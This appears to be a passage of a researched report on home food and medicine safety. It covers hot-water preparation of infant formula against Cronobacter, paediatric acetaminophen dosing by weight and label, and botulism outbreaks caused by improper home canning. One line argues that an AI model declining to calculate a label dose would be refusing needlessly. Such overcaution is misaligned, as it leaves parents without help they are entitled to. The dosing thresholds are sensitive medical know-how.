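Both models calculate relative risk. Nobody knew how many cells it takes to infect a baby, so the modellers couldn't estimate how many infections hot water would prevent. If the risk is already very small, even a 10,000-fold reduction may prevent only a few infections.

### How fast the bacteria multiply

At 37 to 43 °C, *Cronobacter* doubles about every 20 minutes. In a bottle kept warm for four hours, a single cell could double 12 times and become 4,096 cells. For this reason, the instructions limit how long a feed may stand, and WHO allows no more than 15 minutes for re-warming one. Investigators have linked at least one outbreak to bottles left in warmers for long periods.

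Growth is slower on a kitchen counter, but sources disagree about how much slower. BfR gives about two hours per doubling at room temperature, which turns one cell into four over four hours. *Inactivation kinetics of Cronobacter sakazakii and Salmonella enterica* (Kaur, Fay and colleagues, 2026) cites a doubling time of 40 minutes at 22 °C, which turns one cell into 64 over the same period. In the 2004 model, risk rises thirtyfold with every two extra hours at 25 °C, which implies a doubling every 24 minutes. That is close to the rate at body temperature, so the model probably overestimates the risk from a bottle left out in a cool room.

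The usual time limits still leave some margin. WHO, BfR and the FDA all tell parents to throw away an unrefrigerated feed after two hours, which is about when the bacteria in the model start growing. In a refrigerator at 5 to 10 °C, according to BfR, the bacteria take 37 hours to start growing and then double only roughly every five hours, so the common 24-hour limit for refrigerated formula ends well before growth starts. But a half-finished bottle also contains new bacteria from the baby's saliva, and the FDA says to discard it.

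How much the bacteria must multiply to make a baby ill depends on the infectious dose. BfR puts this at 1,000 to 10,000 cells per meal, whereas WHO warns that a small number of cells may be enough. This difference explains much of their disagreement about water. At the upper end of the contamination that WHO reports, 66 cells per 100 grams, a 13-gram serving of powder holds about nine cells, which need seven doublings to pass 1,000. That takes 2 hours 20 minutes at body temperature, or 14 hours at BfR's rate for room temperature. If BfR is right about the dose, a baby who drinks the bottle promptly is safe even if nothing has killed the bacteria, but if a handful of cells is enough, the bacteria already in the powder can cause illness however promptly the baby is fed.

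Even on BfR's figures, there are exceptions. The most heavily contaminated sample in the rejected batch had 560 cells per gram, so two grams of it would contain more than 1,000 cells before any growth. Such clumps are very rare, but the infections are very rare too.

### Where the official advice differs

| | WHO | BfR (Germany) | FDA (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy full-term baby over two months | Water at 70 °C or hotter | Water at about 20–50 °C, within the manufacturer's directions | Label directions |
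| Healthy full-term baby under two months | Sterile liquid formula if available, otherwise water at 70 °C or hotter | Same as above, using boiled water | Sterile liquid formula is safer; otherwise hot water |
| Premature baby or weak immunity | Sterile liquid formula if available, otherwise water at 70 °C or hotter | A doctor decides case by case | Sterile liquid formula is safer; otherwise hot water |
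| Keeping a mixed feed in the refrigerator at home | Up to 24 hours | Not advised | Up to 24 hours |

The word "boiled" causes confusion because boiling makes the water safe, while mixing the powder with water that is still hot kills bacteria in the powder. If a parent boils a kettle and lets it cool to lukewarm before adding the powder, the water is safe but bacteria in the powder may survive. International labelling rules, as FSANZ sets them out, require instructions to specify safe or previously boiled water and do not mention 70 °C. FSANZ's own model of best practice in Australia and New Zealand uses boiled and cooled water and feeding within two hours, which is close to the German position.

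BfR is less strict than WHO about water temperature but stricter about storage. It omits the step of killing bacteria with hot water and relies on the baby drinking the feed at once, so it reserves advance preparation for places such as hospitals and nurseries. For night feeds and journeys, it suggests carrying the powder in a clean, dry bottle and the boiled water in a flask, and mixing them just before the feed. An assistant that combined BfR's lukewarm water with WHO's 24-hour storage would give a home procedure that neither body recommends, even though the FDA accepts something like it for most babies.

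Using comfortably warm water as a compromise between hot and room temperature would be worse than either, because it brings the feed close to the 50 °C that performed worst in the 2006 model.

### Weighing the reasons

BfR argues that the modelled 4-log reduction does not happen in an ordinary bottle, because killing that many bacteria takes something like two minutes at 70 °C and a small bottle cools too quickly. Experiments support this. In *Preparation of Powdered Infant Formula*, Losio, Pavoni and colleagues (2018) added low levels of *Cronobacter* and *Salmonella* to powder and mixed it with water at 70 °C, and both bacteria survived.

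Kaur and colleagues, who include FDA scientists, tested this in more detail. They sprayed four strains of each bacterium onto milk-based and soy-based powder, stored it for a month, and mixed it in plastic bottles with water at five temperatures. Small bottles held one scoop of powder and 59 ml of water, and large bottles held four scoops and 237 ml. Water at 25 or 45 °C killed almost none of the bacteria. Water at 70 °C produced formula at only 52 to 63 °C in the small bottles and 61 to 69 °C in the large ones. In the small bottles, the 70 °C water reduced *Cronobacter* by 1.9 logs in milk-based formula, so roughly one cell in 80 survived, and by 4.1 logs in soy-based formula. Water at 85 or 100 °C usually achieved a reduction of about 4 logs or more.

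In several bottles the count then rose again, in one case by about 2.5 logs within ten minutes. *Cronobacter* cannot multiply that fast, so the heat had probably only injured many cells, which then recovered enough to be counted. The first readings therefore probably overstate how many cells the heat killed. On the other hand, the researchers used far more bacteria than natural contamination would introduce, and they chose strains that tolerate heat and drying.

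BfR is therefore right that 70 °C water does not reliably give a 4-log reduction, but that doesn't mean lukewarm water is as good. A 2-log reduction would reduce the nine cells in the earlier example to an average of 0.09, so most such bottles would contain none. The 2004 model can also account for partial failures. If four bottles in five get the full 4-log reduction and the fifth gets only 2 logs, the risk is about 480 times lower than with no treatment, compared with 5 times lower if the fifth gets no reduction.

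The argument that hot water destroys nutrients is weaker. WHO reports a test in which researchers mixed four powdered formulas with boiling water, and only vitamin C fell significantly, by 6 to 66%. Manufacturers had added extra to allow for losses in storage, so three of the four still contained more than their labels stated. The fourth had 9.0 mg per 100 calories, above the international minimum of 8. This was a single study of vitamins, and BfR points out that European law limits how much extra a manufacturer can add. Still, water at 70 °C should do less damage than boiling water. Specialty formulas for babies with metabolic and other medical conditions are the important exception. Some have labels that warn against heating above 100 °F (38 °C), and the FDA says to follow them. If a premature baby is on one of these formulas, the hot-water advice could conflict with the label, and that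 is a question for the baby's doctor, not an assistant.

Scalding is BfR's best argument, at least for older babies. WHO proposes labels and training, which may reduce burns but won't eliminate them. Two to four infections are reported in the United States each year. If 95% of them are in babies of two months or younger, older babies account for about one reported case every five to ten years. Even if the true number were ten times higher, using hot water for all older babies could prevent at most about two infections a year nationwide. Parents would have to prepare many millions of bottles with water that can burn a child, and very few serious scalds would cancel the benefit.

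The balance is different for newborns because nearly all the infections occur in the first two months of life. BfR's range of 20 to 50 °C also covers healthy full-term newborns, but its case for including them depends heavily on an infectious dose that nobody has established. The American approach, which reserves the extra steps for higher-risk infants, fits this evidence better than a single temperature for every baby.

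WHO also writes for households that BfR's advice is not meant for, such as those with a 35 °C room and no refrigerator, where a feed may stay warm for as long as the baby takes to drink it. The 2004 model assumed that 2.5% of servings contained contaminated powder, about 12 times the rate in the German survey of 2010. A parent in Hamburg with clean water and recently tested powder starts from a much lower risk. Where parents cannot boil water, WHO's fallback is safe water at room temperature and immediate feeding, which is roughly what BfR recommends for healthy babies.

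Neither approach protects against every microbe. Hot water can make dormant spores of *Bacillus cereus* germinate, which is one reason for WHO's two-hour limit, and 70 °C does not kill botulinum spores. FAO and WHO experts met again in June 2026 after outbreaks and recalls. WHO (2026) announced the meeting as part of its advice on powdered formula, which dates back to 2004. Food Safety Magazine's *FAO/WHO Experts Recommend Updating Codex Powdered Infant Formula Guidance* (2026) reports that the experts recommended updating the guidance for consumers because the current preparation advice may not deal adequately with botulism bacteria or with cereulide, a toxin that *B. cereus* makes. The 70 °C rule addresses *Cronobacter* and, by extension, *Salmonella*, so an assistant should not present it as making powder sterile.

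### Reaching 70 °C in a kitchen

A critical limit can be sound even when the household instructions for reaching it fail. WHO tells hospital staff to check the water temperature with a sterile thermometer, but it tells parents to go by time instead and use the water no more than 30 minutes after it boils. The instructions for parents don't specify how much water to boil, although a cupful cools much faster than a full kettle.

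In *Assessing Hot Water Reconstitution Instructions and Labeling of Powdered Infant Formula*, Beary, Daly and colleagues (2025) tested at Cornell University whether instructions like these work. They heated different volumes of water in different vessels, with and without a lid, let it cool on or off the heat source, and poured it into bottles of different sizes and materials. In many cases the water had fallen below 70 °C before it was mixed with the powder. The earlier version of the paper, *Assessing Hot Water Reconstitution Practices and Labeling of Powdered Infant Formula*, reports that the formula ranged from 58.9 to 81.9 °C just after shaking.

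Two fluid ounces of water in a small glass bottle cooled fastest, because such a small amount loses much of its heat to the glass. Newborns have the greatest need for formula made with hot water, but they also drink the smallest feeds, so their bottles are the least likely to stay hot.

Beary and colleagues also tested a popular shortcut, the "hot shot", in which the parent mixes the powder with a little hot water and then tops up the bottle with room-temperature water so that the feed is ready to drink almost at once. For example, 60 ml of water at 95 °C and 180 ml at 20 °C mix to about 39 °C, close to the temperature at which *Cronobacter* grows fastest. The small amount of hot water therefore has to kill the bacteria before the cooler water goes in, while also losing heat to the powder and the bottle. In the Cornell tests, the method left the formula below 70 °C.

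Some preparation machines work in the same way. *Study raises infant formula preparation concerns* (Whitworth, 2023) reports that researchers at Swansea University tested the water from machines and kettles in British homes. They recommended that labels state that the powder is not sterile, specify water above 70 °C and explain the risk of using cooler water. The UK's Food Standards Agency responded that it was working with the product safety regulator to decide whether further action was necessary. A parent with such a machine may believe that it heats the water enough, and an assistant given only the 70 °C rule has no reason to question this unless it asks how the parent heats the water.

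The method that worked in the Cornell tests was to pour hot water into the bottle, wait until a thermometer in the bottle read 165 °F (73.8 °C), and then add the powder. The formula stayed at or above 70 °C in almost all cases. The extra few degrees allow for the heat that the powder absorbs.

How the bottle is cooled after mixing also matters. Kaur and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which water at 73.8 °C reduced *Cronobacter* by more than 5 logs when the bottle cooled at room temperature, but by much less when it was put under cold running water straight after mixing. WHO tells parents to cool the bottle immediately under a tap or in iced water, to bring it to drinking temperature and limit bacterial growth. This may cut short the heat treatment, as running cold water over a pressure canner would. The FDA tells parents to let the feed cool to body temperature but doesn't say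 how. It would still be unsafe for an assistant to invent a waiting time, because a longer wait also gives surviving bacteria more time in warm milk and keeps a scalding bottle near the baby for longer.

American instructions leave similar gaps. FDA's *Help Prevent Cronobacter Illness* gives the 70 °C limit for higher-risk infants, while the FDA's page for health professionals expresses it as boiling the water and letting it cool in the pot for five minutes. That page gives the boiling time for these infants as one minute in one place and five in another. The difference hardly matters for *Cronobacter* in the powder, because the powder is added only after the water has cooled. The size of the pot, the amount of water and the type of bottle matter more, and the page specifies none of them. Beary and colleagues found that the labels on American formula did not explain the hot-water steps in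 detail either, so a parent without a thermometer has little except the cooling time to rely on.

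## How is home medicine dosing guidance validated?

A medicine dose depends on the person taking it as well as the product, so the validated procedure for a children's painkiller includes a calculation. Liquid acetaminophen (paracetamol) is the most common example. CHPA's *Briefing Book* (2011), submitted to the FDA by the trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines, cites a survey in which 12% of American children aged 11 or under had taken the medicine in the previous week.

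Dosing guidance for a child sets the amount in one dose, the shortest time between doses and the most the child may take in 24 hours. Researchers express the amounts per kilogram of body weight, and the manufacturer converts them into millilitres of one particular liquid. For a two-year-old who weighs 12 kg (about 26 lb), the dose on the label of the standard American syrup is 5 mL, which contains 160 mg of acetaminophen. That is about 13 mg/kg, within the recommended range of 10 to 15 mg/kg.

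### Where the range comes from

Some of the evidence comes from fever trials. Nabulsi, Tamim and colleagues (2005), in *Equal antipyretic effectiveness of oral and rectal acetaminophen*, gave 51 feverish children one dose each, either 15 mg/kg by mouth or 15 or 35 mg/kg rectally, and took their temperatures every hour for six hours. The oral and rectal doses reduced fever equally well. By 2005, 15 mg/kg by mouth was already the standard for judging other treatments.

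Blood tests help explain why doses in this range work. Doctors treating pain aim for about 10 mg of the drug per litre of blood. *Perioperative Acetaminophen Dosing in Obese Children* (Anderson and Cortinez, 2023) associates this level with a fall of 2.6 points on a ten-point pain scale. The target comes from children recovering from tonsil operations, and according to *A review of perioperative anesthesia and analgesia for infants*, nobody has explored whether it holds in all circumstances.

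A simple formula links the dose to the blood level:

peak level = dose per kg × fraction absorbed ÷ volume per kg

The volume is the amount of fluid in which the drug appears to be dissolved. It rises in proportion to body weight, which is why doctors prescribe the same dose per kilogram. *Dosing Strategies for High-Alert Medications in Obese Pediatric Patients* gives a volume of 0.7 to 1.2 litres per kilogram in children and an absorbed fraction of 85 to 98%. For the 12 kg child, 13.3 mg/kg would therefore produce a peak of between 9 and 19 mg per litre if absorption were instant. Real peaks are lower because absorption takes time.

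The gap between doses depends on how fast the body removes the drug. In children, the level halves every 1.5 to 4.2 hours. Four hours after a dose, a child at the fast end has 16% left and a child at the slow end has 52%. If both kept taking a dose every four hours, the peak would rise by about a fifth in the first child and roughly double in the second. A parent can't tell how quickly their child removes the drug, so the label needs a daily maximum as well as a minimum gap.

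Sources disagree about that maximum. *A multicenter, randomized, open-label, active-comparator trial*, a study of fever treatments, gives a ceiling of 75 mg/kg a day, which equals five doses of 15 mg/kg. American labels also allow five doses. *Pain Management in Children Admitted to the Emergency Room* gives a ceiling of 60 mg/kg a day. Five 5 mL doses would give the 12 kg child 67 mg/kg, which is under the first limit but over the second.

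Acetaminophen has a thin safety margin, unlike the green bean times, so a parent should not assume that an extra dose is harmless. According to *Acetaminophen administration in pediatric age*, liver damage is mainly a risk above 90 mg/kg a day, but some doctors have reported harm at 75 mg/kg a day and couldn't explain why those children were susceptible.

British guidance limits children to four doses of paracetamol a day. In *Paracetamol plus ibuprofen for the treatment of fever in children (PITCH)*, a British trial, 6 of the 52 children on paracetamol alone received a fifth dose within the first 24 hours, even though a nurse had supervised the first dose. An American label would have allowed the fifth dose. An assistant should take the dose and the maximum number of doses a day from the same label, because each country set them together.

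The evidence also covers only short periods. *Paracetamol (acetaminophen) use in infants and children*, a critical review, lists a 1972 study that followed 80 children for six hours or less and a 2011 study that followed 75 patients for 48 hours. The reviewers argue that nobody has shown the drug to be safe for brain development. This does not show that the drug is harmful, but it does mean that the drug has been tested for brief relief of fever or pain, not for longer use. American labels tell parents to stop and ask a doctor if a fever lasts more than three days or pain more than five.

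### From a range to a line on the label

Parents need to know what volume of medicine to give, and a dose range per kilogram doesn't specify one. In 1983 McNeil Consumer Healthcare, the maker of Tylenol, drew up a schedule of weight and age bands designed to keep each dose between 10 and 15 mg/kg. Its *Citizen Petition to Amend the Tentative Final Monograph* (1999) describes the schedule. As a check, the last two columns below show the dose in mg/kg for the lightest and heaviest child in each band.

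| Weight | Age | Syrup (160 mg/5 mL) | Lightest child | Heaviest child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–35 lb | 2–3 years | 5 mL | 14.7 mg/kg | 10.1 mg/kg |
| 36–47 lb | 4–5 years | 7.5 mL | 14.7 mg/kg | 11.3 mg/kg |
| 48–59 lb | 6–8 years | 10 mL | 14.7 mg/kg | 12.0 mg/kg |
| 60–71 lb | 9–10 years | 12.5 mL | 14.7 mg/kg | 12.4 mg/kg |
| 72–95 lb | 11 years | 15 mL | 14.7 mg/kg | 11.1 mg/kg |

Every child in the right weight band gets between 10 and 15 mg/kg. The dose per kilogram is just under 15 mg at the bottom of each band and falls as the child grows towards the next band.

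Age is a weaker guide than weight. The dose listed for ages 2 to 3 would give a small two-year-old of 20 lb (9.1 kg) 17.6 mg/kg, and five doses would come to 88 mg/kg, very close to the level at which doctors expect liver damage. McNeil's chart therefore told parents to use weight if possible and age otherwise. FDA's *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Monograph M013* (2022), the rule that sets doses for non-prescription painkillers, still goes by age alone. Manufacturers first added the weight column voluntarily, and CHPA's *OTC Industry Supports FDA Advisory Committee Recommendations on New Dosing Instructions* (2011) reports that the FDA's advisers wanted it on every label.

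The two columns can give different doses. An eight-year-old who weighs 75 lb gets 15 mL by weight and 10 mL by age. If the child is simply tall, the weight column is probably right. If the child is obese, the right dose is less clear, because the body's rate of removing the drug does not rise in proportion to weight. The review of dosing in obese children found mostly computer models, and reported a risk of too little pain relief at standard doses and of liver damage at higher ones. A pharmacist should settle that case, and the smaller dose is safer in the meantime.

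Britain kept age bands but made them narrower. Under the old table, a one-year-old could get the same dose as a six-year-old, according to the medicines regulator, the MHRA. From late 2011 each band had a single dose. Eyers and Beasley were concerned that dosing by age can give the wrong amount, so they compared British age-based doses with the weights of light, average and heavy children. The MHRA replied in its notice *Paracetamol* that hospitals dose by weight but parents can't always do this at home. An assistant that asks for the child's weight removes some of that difficulty.

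### The same spoonful at three times the strength

A dose measured by volume is correct for only one concentration. Until 2011, American drops for infants contained 80 mg in 0.8 mL, about three times the strength of the syrup for older children. In the case of the 12 kg child, 5 mL of those drops would have contained 500 mg, or 42 mg/kg, and two such doses in a day would have exceeded the 75 mg/kg ceiling. The opposite mistake would have given this child too little, because the right amount of drops was 1.6 mL, and 1.6 mL of syrup contains only 51 mg.

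The FDA had linked confusion between the two liquids to severe liver damage and deaths. In June 2009, three of its advisory committees voted 36 to 1 for a single concentration. Manufacturers agreed in May 2011 to replace the drops with the 160 mg/5 mL strength, but the change was voluntary and old stock stayed on sale. That December, FDA (2011) warned that shops were selling infant acetaminophen in three strengths. The warning showed two boxes labeled "New", only one of which held the new liquid.

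The change also made previously correct advice wrong. McNeil's petition and CHPA's briefing are still online, and both contain dosing tables for the old drops. If an assistant accurately quoted the manufacturer's old figure of 1.6 mL for a two-year-old, a child given that amount of the new liquid would get about a third of the intended dose. Asking the parent to read the concentration off the bottle prevents this error.

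### Testing the instructions on parents

A parent who reads the right line can still measure the wrong amount. Researchers have tested how parents measure doses, much as the Cornell team tested hot-water instructions for formula. Shonna Yin, a paediatrician at New York University, led much of this work.

Yin, Dreyer and colleagues (2014), in *Unit of measurement used and parent medication dosing errors*, studied 287 parents whose children had been prescribed liquid medicine in one of two emergency departments. The parents said by phone what dose they were giving, then came back to the hospital and measured it. The researchers counted a measured dose as an error if it was more than 20% off. They found that 39% of parents made an error compared with the dose they meant to give, and 41% compared with the dose the doctor had prescribed.

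Parents who thought in teaspoons or tablespoons mismeasured their intended dose 42.5% of the time, compared with 27.6% for those who thought only in millilitres. In an interview for NICHD's *Spoon measurements contribute to many child drug-dosing errors*, Yin explained that confusing a teaspoon with a tablespoon changes the dose threefold, and confusing a millilitre with a teaspoon changes it fivefold. About 30% of the parents who thought in spoons used a kitchen spoon, compared with 1% of the others. The odds of an error were twice as high for parents who thought in spoons, and the chance was about 50% higher, although the interview's introduction says the chance doubled. Parents who think in millilitres may also be more careful in other ways, though the researchers adjusted for education, language and several other differences.

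In a randomised experiment, Yin's group recruited 2,110 English- and Spanish-speaking parents at clinics in three American cities and assigned each to one of five combinations of units on the label and the measuring tool. Healio's *Parents make fewer medication errors with oral syringes vs. dosing cups* (2016) reports that every parent measured 2.5, 5 and 7.5 mL with a cup and two kinds of oral syringe, nine doses in all. About 84% made at least one error, and 21% measured more than double the right dose at least once. Two-thirds of the errors were overdoses.

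Although 84% of parents made at least one error, each measured nine doses, and only about one dose in four was wrong. The choice of tool made the largest difference, with errors in 43% of cup measurements and 16% of syringe measurements. Units mattered much less once parents had a proper measuring tool. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, only labels that used teaspoons alone led to clearly more errors than labels that used millilitres.

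Units have a larger effect earlier, when a parent chooses a measuring tool. In a separate part of the same experiment, Yin, Parker and colleagues had parents choose a tool from photographs before measuring anything (*Effect of Medication Label Units of Measure on Parent Choice*). A kitchen spoon was the choice of 27.7% of parents whose label mentioned teaspoons, compared with 8.3% of those with a millilitre-only label. Printing "mL" next to "teaspoon" did not help. An assistant that writes "5 mL (1 teaspoon)" may therefore lead some parents to choose a kitchen spoon.

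The parents measured doses for an imaginary child, and 77% of them had limited health literacy, so error rates may be lower in the general population. Most of the errors would do little harm on their own. A dose 20% too large gives the 12 kg child 16 mg/kg, whereas a doubled dose gives 27 mg/kg. But a parent with a badly marked cup may repeat the error at every dose, and five doses in a day that are each 20% too large add up to 80 mg/kg.

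A follow-up experiment in 2017 tested ways to reduce parents' dosing errors. In it, 83.5% of parents made at least one error and 29.3% made at least one large error, according to MDedge's *Clearer instructions linked to fewer medication dosing errors*. Parents did better when the size of the tool matched the dose, presumably because a syringe that is too small must be filled twice and one that is too large has coarser marks. Drawings of the correct amount also reduced large overdoses, according to The Hospitalist.

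Later trials suggest that teaching caregivers also reduces errors. In *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, 54% of caregivers made errors after standard counselling and 30% after clearer teaching. Those figures include very small deviations; only 12.5% and 2.5% of caregivers, respectively, were off by more than 10%. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a 2026 review, includes a trial in which staff used pictures and asked parents to repeat the instructions back. For medicines given as needed, which is how most parents use acetaminophen, errors fell from 40% to 15.6%. The trial combined this method with other help, so it is unclear how much the repetition contributed, and the teachers were people rather than AI assistants. Still, an assistant can easily ask which line on the syringe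 the parent is going to fill to.

Dosing errors can come from the measuring device itself. *Quantifying household liquid medicine dosing errors in Sri Lanka* found that more than 93% of household spoons held less than they should, and only 53.4% of measuring cups were accurate at every volume tested. A parent who follows the instructions correctly with an undersized spoon will still give too little medicine.

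### What manufacturers now put in the box

American guidance has absorbed much of this research. FDA's *Over-the-Counter Pediatric Oral Liquid Drug Products Containing Acetaminophen* (2015) tells manufacturers to:

- make every single-ingredient children's liquid 160 mg per 5 mL, and print that figure beside the drug's name in type of the same size
- give directions in millilitres only
- include a syringe or cup marked only in millilitres
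- say exactly what is "new" about a product that carries the word, and drop the word after six months

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and its single concentration does not apply to liquids that combine acetaminophen with other drugs. It does not address whether the supplied device delivers the volume it shows. It also treats cups and syringes as equally acceptable, because the FDA issued it a year before the large experiment found cups much worse than syringes.

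Someone whose bottle came with a cup faces conflicting advice. In a 2011 notice, the FDA told parents to use only the device in the box. At the time, droppers and syringes for different strengths were in the same medicine cabinets. Yin advises parents to ask a doctor or pharmacist for a standard tool if they lack one, and considers the oral syringe the most accurate. A syringe marked in millilitres measures volume correctly whatever the strength of the liquid, so a pharmacist's syringe is a reasonable replacement for a cup, though a dropper left over from another medicine is not.

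Labels continue to change. FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order OTC000035* (2024), for example, would add a warning about severe skin reactions. An assistant should therefore follow the label on the parent's bottle and use its own stored copy as a check.

### What an assistant can calculate

Unlike a canning time, an acetaminophen dose comes from a formula. Researchers have tested the formula across a range of weights, and the manufacturer has used it to calculate every dose on the label. Deferring to this guidance means doing the calculation within the label's limits. An assistant that declined would be refusing needlessly and leaving the parent to do the same calculation alone.

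To calculate a dose, the assistant needs the child's weight and age, the concentration printed on the bottle, any doses given in the past 24 hours and any other medicines the child is taking. For the 12 kg two-year-old, the assistant finds the 24–35 lb line, which lists 5 mL, and checks that 160 mg divided by 12 kg is between 10 and 15 mg/kg. It then tells the caregiver the dose in millilitres, the earliest time for the next dose and how many more doses the child can have that day.

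The assistant should ask separately whether the weight is in pounds or kilograms. If the parent types "26" and means pounds but the assistant assumes kilograms, it will place the child in the 48–59 lb band and give a dose of 10 mL, or 27 mg/kg. The child's age reveals the mistake, since a two-year-old who weighs 26 kg would be extraordinarily heavy.

An assistant can also err by using the formula to calculate a personal dose. For a 12 kg child, the maximum of 15 mg/kg gives 180 mg, or 5.6 mL of syrup. The label doesn't list that dose, which is harder to measure than 5 mL and exceeds the 162.5 mg that the FDA's monograph allows at ages 2 and 3. Even though the arithmetic is correct, this is improvising, because it bypasses the rounding in the dosing bands that keeps small errors from mattering.

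### Where the calculation stops

Age takes priority over weight for children under two, because the monograph lists no dose for them, only an instruction to consult a doctor. If the 12 kg child were 20 months old, the weight line would no longer be enough. Doctors have dosing figures for this age. FDA advisers favoured printing them in 1997 and again, from six months of age, in 2011, and CHPA's briefing describes a chart from the American Academy of Pediatrics that starts at 6 lb. An assistant can tell the parent that a doctor or nurse will be able to give a dose over the phone, which is more useful than a warning alone.

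For the youngest babies, calling a doctor matters for more than getting the dose. The Academy accepts use without a doctor only from three months, and McNeil's proposed label told parents always to call a doctor about a fever in a baby under four months, because a fever at that age may need a diagnosis more than a painkiller. Blood samples from 144 children showed that the youngest removed the drug at less than a tenth of the mature rate, after adjustment for size. Young babies also make less of the by-product that damages the liver. These differences have opposite effects on risk, and a weight-based calculation can't show which matters more for a particular baby.

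Illness also limits the guidance. Under the acetaminophen label, parents should ask a doctor if the child has liver disease, and a doctor or pharmacist if the child takes the blood thinner warfarin. The monograph's kidney disease warning covers only aspirin and related drugs. But the kidneys clear what remains of acetaminophen after the liver processes it, and the investigators in one fever trial chose a dose of 10 mg/kg partly to protect the kidneys. An assistant should also refer parents to a doctor if their child has kidney disease, although the label does not require it.

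Many cold and flu remedies contain acetaminophen. A parent might ask an AI assistant whether a dose of cold syrup and a dose of children's acetaminophen together stay under the daily maximum. The label forbids taking two products that contain acetaminophen, even if the total is below that maximum, so the assistant should not approve the combination by adding up the milligrams. It should instead help the parent find the ingredient on both boxes and choose one product.

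The case against cutting up adult medicine for a child is less clear-cut than it looks. The monograph allows a children's product in 325 mg units to list half a unit as the dose for ages 2 and 3. Half a 325 mg adult tablet contains the same 162.5 mg, yet a product labelled only for adults must tell parents to consult a doctor for anyone under 12. Besides arithmetic mistakes, this restriction guards against differences in tablet strength and ingredients. Half of a 500 mg tablet would give a 12 kg child 21 mg/kg, and some adult painkillers combine acetaminophen with aspirin, which can cause children with a viral infection to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver.

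## What happened when people changed the procedure?

Outbreak investigations and hospital reports show what can happen when someone departs from a validated procedure. They are much less useful for estimating how often such departures cause harm, because millions of uneventful ones go unreported.

### The Ohio potluck

On 19 April 2015, a guest at a church potluck in Fairfield County, Ohio, brought a potato salad made with home-canned potatoes. The cook had processed the jars in a boiling-water canner, which doesn't get hot enough to kill botulinum spores, and had not heated the potatoes after opening the jars, a step that might have destroyed the toxin.

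*Large Outbreak of Botulism Associated with a Church Potluck Meal*, by McCarty, Angelo and colleagues, describes what followed. Two days after the meal, the local hospital reported one patient with suspected botulism. Four more arrived within two hours, and one patient died of respiratory failure that afternoon. The CDC sent 50 doses of antitoxin. Of the 77 people who had eaten at the potluck, 29 fell ill (25 confirmed cases and 4 probable). Eleven needed a ventilator, but nobody else died. The hospital had to transfer 22 patients to Columbus, about 30 miles away.

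The guests had shared 52 dishes, and the church had already thrown away the leftovers. Investigators interviewed 75 of the 77 people about what they had eaten and calculated a risk ratio for each food, which is the share of eaters who fell ill divided by the share of non-eaters who did. The ratio was 13.9 for potato salad of any kind (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 41.8) and 9.1 for homemade potato salad alone (3.9 to 21.2). The homemade salad had the lower ratio even though it was the contaminated one. Some patients probably misremembered which salad they had eaten, and both intervals are wide enough for the difference to be chance.

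Laboratory evidence also implicated the potatoes. Investigators recovered 12 food samples from the church dumpster and found botulinum toxin in six. Five of these contained potato salad, and the sixth was macaroni and cheese, which may have picked up the toxin in the dumpster. Tests on 19 patients also found type A toxin or the bacterium that makes it. Together with the cook's account of the canning, these results are strong evidence that the potatoes were the source.

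### Five more canning outbreaks

The Ohio cook used the wrong equipment. Reports on other outbreaks describe different departures from the procedure. The first three cases in the table come from *Three Outbreaks of Foodborne Botulism Caused by Unsafe Home Canning of Vegetables* (Date, Fagan and colleagues, 2011). The New York case comes from *Botulism Outbreak Associated with Home-Canned Peas* (Bergeron, Latash and colleagues), and the Fresno case from *Foodborne Botulism Outbreak After Consumption of Home-Canned Cactus (Nopales)* (Vohra, Barash and colleagues).

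| Outbreak | What the cook did | People with botulism | On a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, September 2008 | Heated green beans and carrots in a water bath for an hour, although the recipe called for pressure | 4 | 3 |
| Washington State, January 2009 | Shortened the recommended time for green beans | 3 | 1 |
| Washington State, June 2009 | Heated asparagus in a water bath for 15 minutes, although the recipe called for pressure | 3 | 2 |
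| New York City, 2018 | Used a boiling-water recipe for peach preserves to can peas | 3 | 3 |
| Fresno, California, 2024 | Boiled the empty jars, then filled them with raw cactus and sealed them | 8 | 2 |

The Ohio cook in 2008 had a sound recipe from a cookbook at least 50 years old. Its pressure-canning times matched those USDA now gives for green beans. But he had no pressure cooker, and "an old farmer's wife" had told him he didn't need one. By the lethality formula for canning, an hour at 100 °C gives at most a 2.2-log reduction, so roughly one spore in 170 survives. The laboratory opened ten more jars from the same batch, and five contained toxin.

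The cause of the Washington outbreak that January is less certain. The cook had shortened the processing time because her house had no air conditioning, but the investigators never learned by how much. They wrote in their paper's summary that none of the three cooks used a pressure cooker, but in the detailed account they wrote that this information was unavailable for the January outbreak. She may therefore have departed from the procedure in two ways, by shortening the time and by not using a pressure cooker.

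In New York, the cook was trying to save frozen peas after her freezer broke down. After the jars cooled, she found one that hadn't sealed and put it in the refrigerator. The USDA guide allows this only for correctly processed food, and the spores in these peas were still alive. She and two relatives ate the peas in a potato salad, and each spent between 34 and 54 days in intensive care. An assistant could make the same mistake by quoting the refrigerator rule to a user without asking how the jars had been processed.

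The Fresno cook had also kept one step of canning and left out another. She boiled the empty jars, which does nothing to spores on the raw vegetables that go into them. She had learned this method from friends and relatives and had used it for years. Only eight guests ate the cactus salad, and all eight fell ill.

Only some of the food in these cases smelled or tasted bad. The beans and carrots in Ohio did both, but the man who had canned them ate them anyway because he disliked wasting food. In Washington, two girls complained that the green beans "smelled like cat litter", but their mother noticed nothing and finished most of their portions. The asparagus smelled and tasted normal to everyone. A bad smell is a good reason to throw food away, but food can be unsafe even when it smells normal.

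The potatoes, the peas and the cactus all went into salads, which people don't reheat. Because heat destroys the toxin, a family could eat badly canned potatoes in hot stew for years, then fall ill the first time somebody put them in a salad. The change that triggered the illness would have come after the canning, in a recipe that looks safe.

### Diluted and homemade formula

A jar of boiled beans is usually harmless and occasionally deadly, but the effect of over-diluted infant formula builds up with each feed. *Oral Water Intoxication in Infants* (Keating, Schears and Dodge, 1991) describes babies at a St Louis hospital who had seizures because their blood sodium had fallen too low. Their caregivers had given them plain water or diluted formula, often because the formula had run out. Repeating the label's directions would not have helped these families much, because they didn't have enough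 powder to follow them.

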